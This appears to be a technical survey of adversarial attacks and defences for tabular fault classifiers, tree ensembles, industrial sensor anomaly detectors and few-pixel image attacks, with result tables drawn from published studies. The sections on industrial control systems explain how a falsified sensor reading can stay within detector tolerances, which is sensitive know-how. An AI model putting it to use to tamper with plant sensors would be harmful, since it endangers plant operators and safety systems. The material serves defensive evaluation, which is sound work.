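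The steel classifiers were harder to fool than the plant classifiers. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the steel classifiers' higher accuracy, but the two neural networks' accuracies differ by less than three percentage points. The number of classes may also matter, because the plant classifier has 22 and the steel classifier has seven.

Zhuo and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent (PGD) and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), two white-box attacks that change every variable. FGSM moves each variable by a single fixed step in the direction that increases the loss. Under the same l2 limit, the one-variable attack succeeded about as often as these two on the plant data and more often on the steel data.

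A perfect search over all the variables would do at least as well as a one-variable search, because it could also change just one. The white-box attacks must therefore have missed changes that work. One likely reason is that they spread the change across too many variables. An l2 limit of 0.2 lets a single variable move by 0.2, but if all 52 variables move equally, each can move by only 0.028. Developers worried about attacks on all the sensors at once should still include a one-variable search in their tests.

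The variables differ greatly in how much damage an attacker can do through them. On the plant network, attacks on variables 17 and 48 needed the smallest changes, while variables 3 and 26 were the most resistant. Some faults are also much easier to disguise than others. For an attacker who could set one variable anywhere in its range, an average of 31 variables could each be used to make fault 4 look like fault 11.

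### Retraining the fault classifier

The defence trains the network on altered samples, but it doesn't produce them with the one-variable attack. Zhuo and colleagues use this procedure:

1. During training, compute the average gradient of the loss for every combination of fault and variable.
2. Select the combinations with the largest gradients. In the experiments, this was the top half.
3. In each training sample, move the variables selected for its fault in the direction that increases the loss.
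4. Add the altered samples to the training data with their original labels.

The 22 classes and 52 variables give 1,144 class-variable pairs, so the top half covers an average of 26 variables per class. The network therefore trains on samples with about 26 small changes, while the attacker makes one change, which may be larger. The method needs gradients, so it doesn't work for the other two classifiers.

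Training on the real one-variable attack would have been computationally feasible, because trying the lowest and highest permitted value of every variable takes 104 queries per sample. A developer could also test a few values in between.

Retraining lowered the success rate of the one-variable attack on both data sets. Zhuo and colleagues plot the rates before and after retraining but do not state them in the text. Although their defence was designed for one-variable attacks, it gave less protection against large changes than general-purpose FGSM training on all the variables.

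Its advantage is clean accuracy, but the gains are small:

| Data | Compared with ordinary training | Compared with FGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | +0.63 points | +2.27 points |
| Steel plates | +0.16 points | +1.76 points |

The steel test set has about 582 plates, so a gain of 0.16 points is one more plate classified correctly. On the plant data, 0.63 points is about 21 of 3,300 samples. The results suggest that the defence did not harm clean accuracy, but they are weak evidence that it improves accuracy.

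Zhuo and colleagues do not state whether they ran the attack again on the retrained networks or reused altered samples made for the original network. This matters because a stored sample exploits a weakness of the old network, and retraining may move that weakness somewhere only a new search would find it. They also report no test in which the attacker changes two or more variables.

Both tests are feasible. With 100 values for each of the 52 variables, a fresh one-variable search takes 5,200 queries per sample. At 100,000 classifications a second, searching the whole plant test set would take about three minutes. Trying every pair of variables on the same grid takes 13.3 million queries per sample, so 100 samples would take under four hours.

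### Hardening tree ensembles

Many tabular models are ensembles of decision trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether variable 3 is below 0.4. Trees have no useful gradients, but they make the one-variable search easier. Changing a variable has no effect until it crosses one of the trees' thresholds, so a search needs to try only one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. It can then find the worst one-variable change exactly, even for a sensor with a continuous scale.

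Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, made this search fast enough for training. Their method follows an input down each tree, tracks which values of which variable would lead to each branch, and abandons any branch that would require changing two variables. It then adds up the results over all the trees to find the best single change. To change more variables, the method makes the best single change, then the next best, and so on. Like CornerSearch, this greedy search can miss changes that work only in combination.

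They used it to train boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The trees had to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in pictures of 784 grey pixels, with each pixel as one variable. Before adding each tree, they changed up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training pictures to attack the current model, then added the altered pictures to that round's training data. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million altered pictures.

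The hardened model needed trees up to six levels deep instead of four. Its test error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary model, a difference of one picture in 1,990.

Kantchelian and colleagues then ran new attacks on 100 test pictures. Under the l0 norm, fooling the hardened model took more changed pixels than fooling any other model they tested, including a neural network and a support vector machine. Under the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms, the hardened model was easier to fool than the ordinary boosted trees.

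The hardened trees' losses under the other norms are more certain than their gain under l0. For the ordinary trees, an exact solver found the smallest change that works. For the hardened trees, the solver couldn't finish even after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues stopped it after an hour and used the best attack it had found. An attack that changes fewer pixels may exist, which would make the l0 gain smaller. Under the other norms, the attacks it found were already smaller than the smallest possible ones for the ordinary trees, and further searching could only widen that gap.

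A plausible explanation is that the hardened trees spread their decision over many pixels. Changing a few pixels then affects only a few of the trees' threshold tests, while a small shift in every pixel can change the results of many tests at once. Whatever the cause, a developer who hardens a model against changes to a few variables should also test it against small changes to all of them.

The exact solver is too slow to generate the attacks used in training. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports that the solver can take up to an hour to produce a single altered input, depending on the size of the model.

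Another approach limits how much any one variable can affect the prediction. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) divides the variables into separate groups and trains each tree on a different group. Suppose 11 trees vote and the right answer wins by 7 to 4. Changing one variable can affect only one tree, so the worst possible result is 6 to 5, and the answer stands. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies the idea to any kind of model, including boosted trees, and gives a guarantee for each prediction. But no single model can use relationships between variables in different groups, which can reduce accuracy when faults show up mainly in those relationships.

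### Training on one attack and facing another

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test on the Tennessee-Eastman process, with three neural networks of different designs, six attacks, five defences and a combination of two of the defences. Each input contains 1,664 numbers, from 52 sensor values at each of 32 moments in time. The attacker may change all of them, each by at most 0.3 standard deviations, so none of the six is a one-variable attack.

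The table gives the accuracy of one of the networks, a temporal convolutional network, when the attacker uses the full 0.3. Without an attack or a defence, its accuracy is 0.90.

| Defence | Random noise | FGSM | FGSM on a copy | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
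| Autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Rounding to 32 levels | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Distillation | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| FGSM training and rounding | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of the first, is vulnerable to a black-box attack, although it looks like the best defence if one tests only FGSM and PGD. An attacker can train a copy of the network from its inputs and outputs, run FGSM on the copy and use the altered samples against the original, which reduces accuracy from 0.87 to 0.26. This attack does more damage than white-box FGSM, a clear sign of gradient masking. FGSM training combined with rounding does well in five columns but fails against PGD.

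Adversarial training gives the most even protection, but the version in the table used PGD attacks of many strengths. When Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained with FGSM at a single strength of 0.1, clean accuracy stayed at 0.90, but the network wasn't protected against weaker (0.05) or stronger (0.2) attacks. Training with PGD at many strengths solved this problem but lowered clean accuracy to 0.77.

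That loss of 13 points contrasts with the slight gain Zhuo and colleagues reported. The networks and data differ, but a defence that causes no such loss may also have been trained against a weak attack. The practical lesson for one-variable training is to vary both the variable and the size of the change.

The benchmark does not show how well its defended networks would perform with one hijacked sensor. Such a sensor might report a value several standard deviations from the truth, far outside the limit of 0.3. It would also supply 32 of the 1,664 numbers, one for each moment in time. For a model that reads a stretch of time, changing only one number is therefore too weak a test of an attacker who controls one sensor.

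### Changes that make no sense in a table

Categories also make it harder to count variables. A network-traffic record might list its protocol as one of several types, which developers usually encode as a row of zeros with a single 1. Changing the protocol means setting one number to 0 and another to 1, so an attacker who may change only one number would produce a record with two protocols or none. The budget should therefore count the original columns instead of the encoded numbers, just as a pixel budget counts whole pixels instead of colour values.

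Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) show in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that an attack's success rate can depend heavily on whether the altered records must be valid. They attacked 1,000 samples classified by a boosted-tree model that detects network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical features. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can contain only 0 or 1. When they corrected the altered records to make them valid, the rate fell to 42.9%.

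A2PM, an attack that takes account of the table's rules, changed 89.2% of the model's predictions. Silva and colleagues compute a robustness score from 0 to 100 that gives very little weight to unrealistic records. In the worst case, the model scored 73 against the unrestricted attacks and 13 against those that follow the rules. A developer who had run only the image attacks and discarded the unrealistic records would have wrongly judged the model robust.

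Newer attacks build the data's rules into the search. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes CaFA, which learns from the data which combinations of values can't occur and adjusts altered records to avoid them. It succeeds more often than earlier methods while changing fewer features. *TabAttackBench* (2025) describes CAPGD, a version of PGD that respects limits on the features. These attacks are designed to keep changes small or plausible, not to find the worst change to a single column.

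### What an attacker can do with one sensor

Zhuo and colleagues consider an intruder who reaches one sensor, physically or through a flaw in the electronics, and adds a small offset to its readings. It is reasonable to assume that the intruder controls few sensors. *Distort to Detect, not Affect* (2022) points out that a plant often has different types of sensors in different network zones, and compromising more of them raises the risk of discovery. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019), found in tests on water-treatment data that hiding an attack from the detector took about three or four sensors on average, and sometimes only one.

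The one-variable success rates overstate what an intruder who has taken over one sensor can do, because the attacker in those tests can choose the most useful of 52 variables separately for every sample. The success rate for any fixed sensor can't be higher than the published rate and will usually be lower. Developers should therefore also report a separate rate for each sensor, which would show which ones to protect first.

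Physical limits narrow the attacker's choice further. The temperature in a large tank can't change by half its range in a second, so a jump that large reveals the attack if the system compares each reading with the last. A classifier that takes readings from only one moment has no earlier reading to compare.

Sensors in a plant also depend on each other. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use this to detect tampering. They train a model to predict a sensor from the other measurements and raise an alarm if the reading is too far from the prediction:

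$$|\,y_s - f_s(y_{-s})\,| > \tau_s$$

Here y_s is the reading of sensor s, f_s is the prediction from the other sensors, and τ_s is the largest difference the system tolerates.

Suppose a sensor reads 0.60, its predicted value is 0.62, and an alarm goes off if the two differ by more than 0.05. An attacker can report anything from 0.57 to 0.67 without setting it off. But the reading is also used to predict a second sensor, with a weight of 0.8. If that prediction is currently exact and the second sensor's tolerance is 0.04, the false reading must also stay between 0.55 and 0.65. Together the two checks leave a range from 0.57 to 0.65. A one-variable attack with a 20% limit could have used any value from 0.48 to 0.72.

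Giving a detector a second, related measurement can be enough to make an attack fail. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes a false water-level reading meant to make a tank run low. When the detector also used a related measurement, the altered readings that escaped detection no longer made the tank run low.

These checks can also be attacked. Ghafouri and colleagues tested them on the Tennessee-Eastman process against an attacker who knew the detectors and wanted to push a critical reading as far as possible without triggering an alarm. The attacks were still very effective, and neural-network detectors were often much easier to exploit than linear ones. Ghafouri and colleagues reduced the damage without increasing the total number of false alarms by tightening the tolerance for the most exposed sensor, the liquid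 level in one of the units, and loosening it for the least exposed, the reactor temperature.

The detectors learn how sensors relate to each other in normal operation, and a real fault disturbs those relations. Alarms may therefore already be sounding when the fault classifier has to name the fault, so operators can't tell from an alarm whether a reading is false or the plant is broken. A developer who wants to use the relations between sensors to limit the changes permitted in training would have to learn them separately for each fault.

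Authentication avoids this problem because it verifies that a reading came from the sensor, whatever the plant is doing. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) concludes that authenticating all sensor signals would prevent tampering with them, though it would somewhat impair normal operations. Authentication would not stop an intruder who physically heats a thermometer, since the false reading would come from the genuine sensor.

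## Whether training on small changes to every pixel also stops few-pixel attacks

Most robust image classifiers published for download were trained to resist small changes to every pixel, limited under the l-infinity or l2 norm. On CIFAR-10, these models resist few-pixel attacks better than undefended ones. But an attacker who can change ten pixels still makes them misclassify more than half of the images they would otherwise get right, and with 20 pixels the share rises to well over four fifths. Models trained under an l1 limit do somewhat better at 20 pixels but lose more accuracy on unaltered images.

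### How big a one-pixel change is

The largest one-pixel change turns a black pixel white or a white pixel black. The table compares the size of this change with the limits developers usually set when training CIFAR-10 models, using a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

| Norm | Largest one-pixel change | Usual training limit | Share of a pixel's possible colours within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
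| l-infinity | 1 | 8/255, or 0.03 | at most 0.03% |
| l2 | 1.73 | 0.5 | 6.5% to 52% |
| l1 | 3 | 12 | all |

Under the l-infinity limit, each of the three colour values can move by up to eight levels in either direction, which allows 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 of the 16.8 million possible colours. The l2 limit allows about half of all colours if the pixel starts as mid-grey, but only about one in 15 if it starts as black or white.

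Successful one-pixel attacks tend to fall outside the l2 limit. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, attacked seven undefended networks. The average l2 size of the one-pixel changes was between 0.67 and 0.75, depending on the network. (They give the largest possible l2 size as 765 colour levels, but that is the l1 size. The l2 size is 442.)

Only the l1 limit, which is 12, allows every one-pixel change. It also allows every four-pixel change, since each pixel adds at most 3 to the l1 size. Changes to more pixels often fit too. Moving a pixel to a random extreme colour changes each of its three values by half the range on average, which adds 1.5 to the l1 size, so a typical eight-pixel change just reaches the limit.

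A model trained only on small changes to every pixel may also resist few-pixel attacks, but the same l-infinity robustness is compatible with almost no few-pixel robustness or a great deal of it. Suppose a classifier is linear, the right class leads by 1, and the lead only just survives when every colour value moves by 8/255 in the worst direction. The absolute values of the 3,072 weights then add up to about 32. If all that weight sits on one pixel, the attacker needs to change that pixel's values by only slightly more than 8/255. If the weight is spread evenly, a full change to one pixel lowers the lead by only about 0.03, so the attacker needs 33 pixels.

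A model that withstands every change within the l1 limit of 12 has a stronger guarantee. No single value can then have a weight above 1/12, so no pixel can lower the lead by more than a quarter, however the weights are spread.

Real networks are not linear, and the slope at a picture poorly predicts the effect of changing a pixel fully. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured this on nine CIFAR-10 models trained under l-infinity or l2 limits, using partly attacked pictures. The correlation between the slope's predictions and the true effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. Training that flattens a model close to each picture may therefore do little about changes this large, and only testing with attacks can show how much it helps.

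### One-pixel attacks on an adversarially trained network

Kotyan and Vargas compared an ordinary ResNet with one adversarially trained on l-infinity attacks. The two had clean accuracies of 92.67% and 87.11% on CIFAR-10. An evolutionary search called CMA-ES looked for few-pixel changes and, separately, for l-infinity changes of a few colour levels out of 255. These are the success rates on 100 random pictures, from the 2019 preprint:

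| What the attacker may change | Ordinary ResNet | Adversarially trained ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 12% | 22% |
| 3 pixels | 52% | 52% |
| 5 pixels | 73% | 66% |
| 10 pixels | 85% | 86% |
| every value, by 1 level | 33% | 3% |
| every value, by 3 levels | 71% | 12% |
| every value, by 5 levels | 76% | 25% |
| every value, by 10 levels | 83% | 57% |

The training clearly worked against the attacks it was meant for. The drop from 33% to 3% is far too large to be due to chance, even with 100 pictures.

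The rise from 12% to 22% may be due to chance. If the two networks were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap of ten points or more 6 to 9 times in 100, depending on the statistical test. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0 to 20 points. Testing about 220 pictures per network would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

The 12% is also unusually low for the ordinary ResNet. One-pixel attacks fooled it on 24% of pictures in a preliminary test that used differential evolution instead of CMA-ES, and on 29% in a later test on different pictures. The adversarially trained network's 22% is much worse than 12%, but slightly better than either of these other figures. The experiment gives no good reason to think that l-infinity training helps against one-pixel attacks, but it is too small to show that the training does harm.

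A developer who has downloaded a model can quickly get a better answer by trying every extreme colour at every pixel of 1,000 pictures.

### Early tests with more pixels

L-infinity training fails most clearly on handwritten digits. Croce and Hein tested three MNIST classifiers: an ordinary network, one trained on l2 attacks, and the one Mądry and colleagues had trained on l-infinity attacks. The attacker could change up to 15 of the 784 pixels. The table gives each network's robust accuracy on 500 pictures under four attacks.

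| Attack | Ordinary training | l-infinity training | l2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool (white-box) | 41.2% | 96.0% | 85.0% |
| PGD0 (white-box) | 3.6% | 60.0% | 34.0% |
| Pointwise Attack (black-box) | 25.6% | 1.6% | 73.0% |
| CornerSearch (black-box) | 9.2% | 0.0% | 55.4% |

The l-infinity model kept a robust accuracy of 96% against SparseFool, a white-box attack, so testing with SparseFool alone would have made it look robust. But the black-box attack CornerSearch broke every picture, and another, the Pointwise Attack (Schott et al., 2018), broke nearly all of them. When white-box attacks do so much worse than black-box ones, it is a sign of gradient masking. The l2 model's robust accuracy was at most 34%, based on the attack that lowered it most, which is still far better than the other two models.

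On CIFAR-10, l-infinity training helped a little against ten-pixel attacks. Under CornerSearch, robust accuracy was 2.2% for the ordinary network, 10.8% for the l-infinity model and 13.8% for the l2 model. Croce and Hein nevertheless concluded that l-infinity training does not help against few-pixel attacks, and 10.8% is too low to be useful for most purposes.

These results also cast doubt on the ten-pixel row in Kotyan and Vargas's table. CornerSearch turned about 86% of the l-infinity model's correct answers into errors, the same rate that CMA-ES reached against the adversarially trained ResNet. Against the ordinary networks, CornerSearch's rate was more than 97%, but CMA-ES's was only 85%. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but CMA-ES probably missed many pixel changes that would have fooled the ordinary ResNet, which would hide a modest benefit from adversarial training.

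### CIFAR-10 under stronger attacks

Zhong and Liu ran Sparse-AutoAttack on ten published CIFAR-10 models trained under l-infinity, l2 or l1 limits, and on one undefended model. They used all 10,000 test pictures, so sampling error is at most about one percentage point. The table gives the range within each group.

| Training limit | Models | Clean accuracy | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
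| None | 1 | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 4 | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| l2, 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| l1, 12 | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |

All ten models resist ten-pixel attacks far better than the undefended one, although none of the l-infinity models trained on changes larger than eight levels. The benefit shrinks quickly as attacks are allowed to change more pixels. For comparison, a model with similar clean accuracy that trained on few-pixel attacks kept 71.6% accuracy at ten pixels.

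The l-infinity models look much safer against older attacks. When the attacker can change ten pixels, their robust accuracy is about 70% against SparseFool alone and 46% to 54% against PGD0.

The groups also differ in more than their norms. Some of the models are larger networks, and some trained on extra pictures made by a generative model. Two pairs allow a fairer comparison, because each pair has the same network and a similar training method:

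| Pair | Limit | Clean accuracy | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | l-infinity | 84.6% | 25.0% | 13.0% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-18 | l2 | 89.8% | 30.6% | 13.8% | 4.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | l-infinity | 92.4% | 22.6% | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | l2 | 95.2% | 43.1% | 22.1% | 10.2% |

In the WideResNet pair, the l2 model does nearly twice as well at every budget. In the ResNet-18 pair, the l2 model is ahead at 10 pixels but behind at 20. Both l2 models have higher clean accuracy than the other model in their pair. A developer choosing between the two kinds has good reason to prefer l2, but should test the particular model.

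The l1 models have the highest robust accuracy at every budget, but they beat the best l2 model by only 2.1 points at ten pixels (45.9% against 43.8%) and 2.8 points at 20 pixels. Their clean accuracy is at least 11 points lower than that l2 model's. However, a ten-pixel attack leaves them with about 57% of their originally correct answers, against 48% for the l2 model. Which type of model is better depends on how often the developer expects an attack.

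Zhong and Liu suggest that the l1 models do better because the l1 norm is the closest convex approximation to l0, and because l1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes in relatively few pixels, so training on them is partly training on few-pixel attacks.

The second reason is only partly right, because an l1 limit allows concentrated changes without requiring them. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped how far any single colour value could move. They tested three l1 attacks on six undefended models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its success with a cap of 32/255 or less. An l1 attack used in training may therefore find spread-out changes that work and never try the one-pixel changes that its limit permits.

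In the same experiment, results for adversarially trained models varied with the attack as well as the training. On l-infinity-trained models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an l1 attack called APGD-L1 lost more than 5% of its success under every cap, even one of 64/255. That would be expected if l-infinity training had blocked many of the small changes and left the large ones open. But SLIDE, another l1 attack, kept at least 95% of its success with a cap of 64/255 on the CIFAR-10 model and a cap of only 4/255 on the ImageNet model.

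CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, is harder to defend. Against attacks that changed up to ten pixels, Zhong and Liu found a robust accuracy of 0.1% for an undefended model, 6.1% to 11.6% for four l-infinity models, and 17.3% to 18.5% for two models trained under an l1 limit of 6. The l1 models again did better, even though their limit guarantees room for only two fully changed pixels.

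### What a newer attack adds

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) introduced GRS, an attack that uses gradients to choose candidate pixels and keeps a change only if it helps the attack. GRS fools models on some pictures that Sparse-AutoAttack misses. With 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, Sparse-AutoAttack alone reduced accuracy to between 5.2% and 8.9% for five l-infinity models and between 4.7% and 13.7% for four l2 models. Using both attacks reduced it to between 2.6% and 7.4% for the l-infinity models and between 3.9% and 11.1% for the l2 models.

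Training on small changes to every pixel, which researchers call dense training, helps most when the attacker can change only a few pixels. When Sparse-AutoAttack could change five pixels, an undefended model kept 5.7% accuracy, a model trained on l-infinity changes kept 44.3%, and a model trained on l2 changes kept 59.7%. When it could change 30 pixels, accuracy fell to 0.7% for the l-infinity model and 0% for the l2 model.

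The five-pixel figures are this newer work's closest results to the one-pixel attack. Every one-pixel change is also a permitted five-pixel change, so a model's one-pixel accuracy can't be lower than its true five-pixel accuracy. The measured 44.3% and 59.7% may overstate the true five-pixel accuracy, but probably not by much, because several strong attacks give nearly the same results at this budget. One-pixel accuracy is probably well above the true five-pixel accuracy, but no one has measured how far it exceeds an undefended model's one-pixel accuracy for these models.

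### ImageNet

The benefit is much less clear on larger photographs. The next table shows the robust accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures after both Sparse-AutoAttack and GRS. Twenty pixels are 0.04% of each picture.

| Network | Training | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 15.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, first robust model | l-infinity | 16.9% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
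| ResNet-50, second robust model | l-infinity | 14.8% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-18 | l-infinity | 9.5% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| XCiT-S12 | l-infinity | 42.9% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

At 20 pixels, the two adversarially trained ResNet-50 models are no better than the ordinary one, given a sampling error of about two points. At 50 pixels they do better, but all three models misclassify nearly every picture. These percentages include pictures that the model misclassified before any attack. Adversarially trained models usually start with lower clean accuracy, so they may keep a larger share of their correct answers than the table suggests. But someone using the classifier would still get about the same number of right answers under attack.

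XCiT-S12, a transformer, does far better than the ResNets. Its design may explain this as much as its training does, but the comparison can't separate the two because it doesn't include an ordinarily trained XCiT. On CIFAR-10, an XCiT-S12 was also the most robust of the five l-infinity models, but only by about three points. A developer who wants a ready-made ImageNet model has a reason to start with XCiT-S12, though they can expect a 50-pixel attacker to defeat it on three quarters of all pictures.

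### Does adversarial training help most against sparse changes?

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang seem to disagree. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (February 2026), they suggest that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks, which change few pixels. They used nine networks, including both convolutional networks and transformers, and four image datasets.

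Unlike in the usual training, they attacked three quarters of the pictures in each batch, and for each one they picked a random norm between l1 and l2. The models were therefore trained on many attacks close to l1, the norm that gives the best few-pixel results on CIFAR-10.

Duhme and colleagues counted the pixels that each attack changed, without limiting their number. For each model and norm, they set the attack's size limit so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. After adversarial training, attacks using norms near l1 generally changed a larger share of the picture, and for some transformers almost all of it. They infer that the training had made sparse changes less effective.

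However, an l1 attack can change more pixels than are needed to fool the classifier. Suppose a classifier makes a mistake either if one black pixel turns white, which has an l1 size of 3, or if every colour value moves by 0.0009, which has an l1 size of about 2.8. An attack with an l1 limit of 2.9 can use only the second change, which alters all 1,024 pixels, even though a one-pixel attack would succeed.

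The choice of algorithm also affects how many pixels change. Duhme and colleagues found that two attacks with nearly the same norm, l1 and l1.01, changed clearly different numbers of pixels on most models. Their procedure may itself have produced part of the increase. If a trained model is harder to fool, the size limit has to rise before accuracy falls to a third. No colour value can move by more than its full range, so a larger total change may have to spread over more pixels.

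Their results don't conflict with the few-pixel tests. If adversarial training spreads a model's decision over more of the picture, attacks should have to spread out too, and changing a few pixels should do less damage. The CIFAR-10 results fit that explanation. But showing that the training helps particularly against sparse changes would require comparing the gain under a pixel budget with the gain under other limits. Kotyan and Vargas compared them for l-infinity training, on 100 pictures, and found that it helped less against sparse changes. The success rate of l-infinity attacks of up to ten levels fell from 83% to 57%, while that of ten-pixel attacks did not change.

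## Training an image classifier on few-pixel attacks

Training on few-pixel attacks protects a classifier from them far better than training under an l1, l2 or l-infinity limit. The best of the ten CIFAR-10 models trained under those limits had a robust accuracy of 16.9% when the attacker could change 20 pixels. Zhong and Liu reached 61.7% by training on sPGD, their gradient-based few-pixel attack, and their model still classified 89.8% of unaltered pictures correctly.

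They used sPGD in two kinds of training, ordinary adversarial training (sAT) and TRADES (sTRADES).

### The recipe

Both methods repeat these steps for every batch of 128 pictures:

1. Choose the projected or the unprojected version of sPGD's gradient at random, and use it for the whole batch.
2. Attack each picture for up to 20 steps. To prepare the model for 20-pixel attacks, let the training attack change 120 pixels.
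3. Stop attacking a picture as soon as the model gets it wrong.
4. Restart the search for pixels only if the choice of pixels has stayed the same for ten steps. In testing, sPGD restarts after three.
5. Update the model on the attacked pictures, using the ordinary loss for sAT or the TRADES loss for sTRADES.

To generate attacks, sTRADES still uses the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the right class a low probability. It uses the TRADES loss only to update the model.

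For CIFAR-10, Zhong and Liu trained a PreActResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, for 100 passes through the training set. They replaced its ReLUs with softplus, a similar function without the sharp corner at zero. The learning rate started at 0.05 and fell by a factor of ten after 25 passes and again after 75.

The attack used in training has to be quick because 100 passes through 50,000 training pictures require five million attacks. A full test runs sPGD for 10,000 steps, which would take up to 500 times as long. Sparse-RS, the random search, can't replace sPGD in training because it is much weaker when both have fewer than about 1,000 steps, and training with 20 steps of it gave almost no robustness.

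The other choices also matter a great deal. Zhong and Liu changed them one at a time in sTRADES and measured robust accuracy under 20-pixel attacks from sAA, which combines two versions of sPGD with Sparse-RS.

| Version of sTRADES | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 61.7% |
| Projected gradient only | 41.5% |
| Unprojected gradient only | 39.4% |
| Switching between the two every five passes | 51.5% |
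| Restart after 3 unchanged steps | 51.7% |
| Restart after 20 unchanged steps | 60.0% |
| Training budget of 20 pixels | 34.0% |
| Training budget of 40 pixels | 39.7% |
| Training budget of 80 pixels | 54.5% |
| Training budget of 160 pixels | 60.2% |
| Training budget of 200 pixels | 55.5% |

The two gradient versions find different changes, so the model needs to train on both. Running both on every picture would double the computation for the attack, while choosing one at random adds none. Switching every five passes works less well, probably because the model adapts to one version before training switches to the other.

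Restarts help an attack that has 10,000 steps, but they waste steps in a short one. If sPGD restarts after three unchanged steps, it can discard its choice of pixels six times in 20 steps without improving any of those choices. If it waits for ten unchanged steps, it can restart only about once.

The training budget has the largest effect. Training on 20-pixel attacks to defend against 20-pixel attacks gives little more than half the robustness of training with a larger budget. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) offer an explanation in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. They compared the pixels that sPGD changed during training with those sAA changed in 20-pixel tests, and found more overlap when the training budget was larger. A short attack often misses the 20 most damaging pixels, but is more likely to include some of them if it can change 120. Even 120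 pixels picked at random would include two or three of any given 20, while 20 random pixels would usually include none.

At 200 pixels, the attack replaces a fifth of the picture, which may leave too little of each training example for the model to recognise it.

When Zhong and colleagues ran sAT without the rule that stops an attack once the model makes a mistake, training with a budget of 120 pixels diverged, and training with 40 pixels produced a model with no real robustness. An attack that continues past that point can drive the loss very high, and the resulting gradients are so large that they disrupt the next update.

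### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhong and Liu trained separate models for attacks of 10, 15 and 20 pixels. They tested each model on all 10,000 test pictures, using the number of pixels it was trained for.

| Pixels the attacker may change | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under sAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | sAT | 86.4% | 57.4% |
| 10 | sTRADES | 89.8% | 71.6% |
| 15 | sAT | 80.9% | 37.6% |
| 15 | sTRADES | 90.3% | 63.7% |
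| 20 | sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| 20 | sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |

sTRADES is better in both columns at every budget, so a developer has no reason to choose sAT here. Its clean accuracy is about four points below the 93.9% of an ordinarily trained network. sAT loses more, probably because it never trains on a clean picture.

sAT is also less predictable, and Zhong and Liu describe its training as relatively unstable. The 15-pixel row is a good example. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes tests of the sAT model trained for 20-pixel attacks at other budgets. At 15 pixels it kept 47.2% on 1,000 pictures, almost ten points more than the model trained specifically for 15-pixel attacks.

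All these robust accuracies are upper limits. The 20-pixel figure for sTRADES is certainly too high, because newer few-pixel attacks and attacks confined to small patches within the same pixel budget both lower it. The models resist sPGD much better than they resist Sparse-RS. The 20-pixel sTRADES model keeps 81.7% accuracy under the stronger version of sPGD but only 61.8% under Sparse-RS, almost the same as under all of sAA's attacks combined. The model has partly learned to produce gradients that mislead the training attack.

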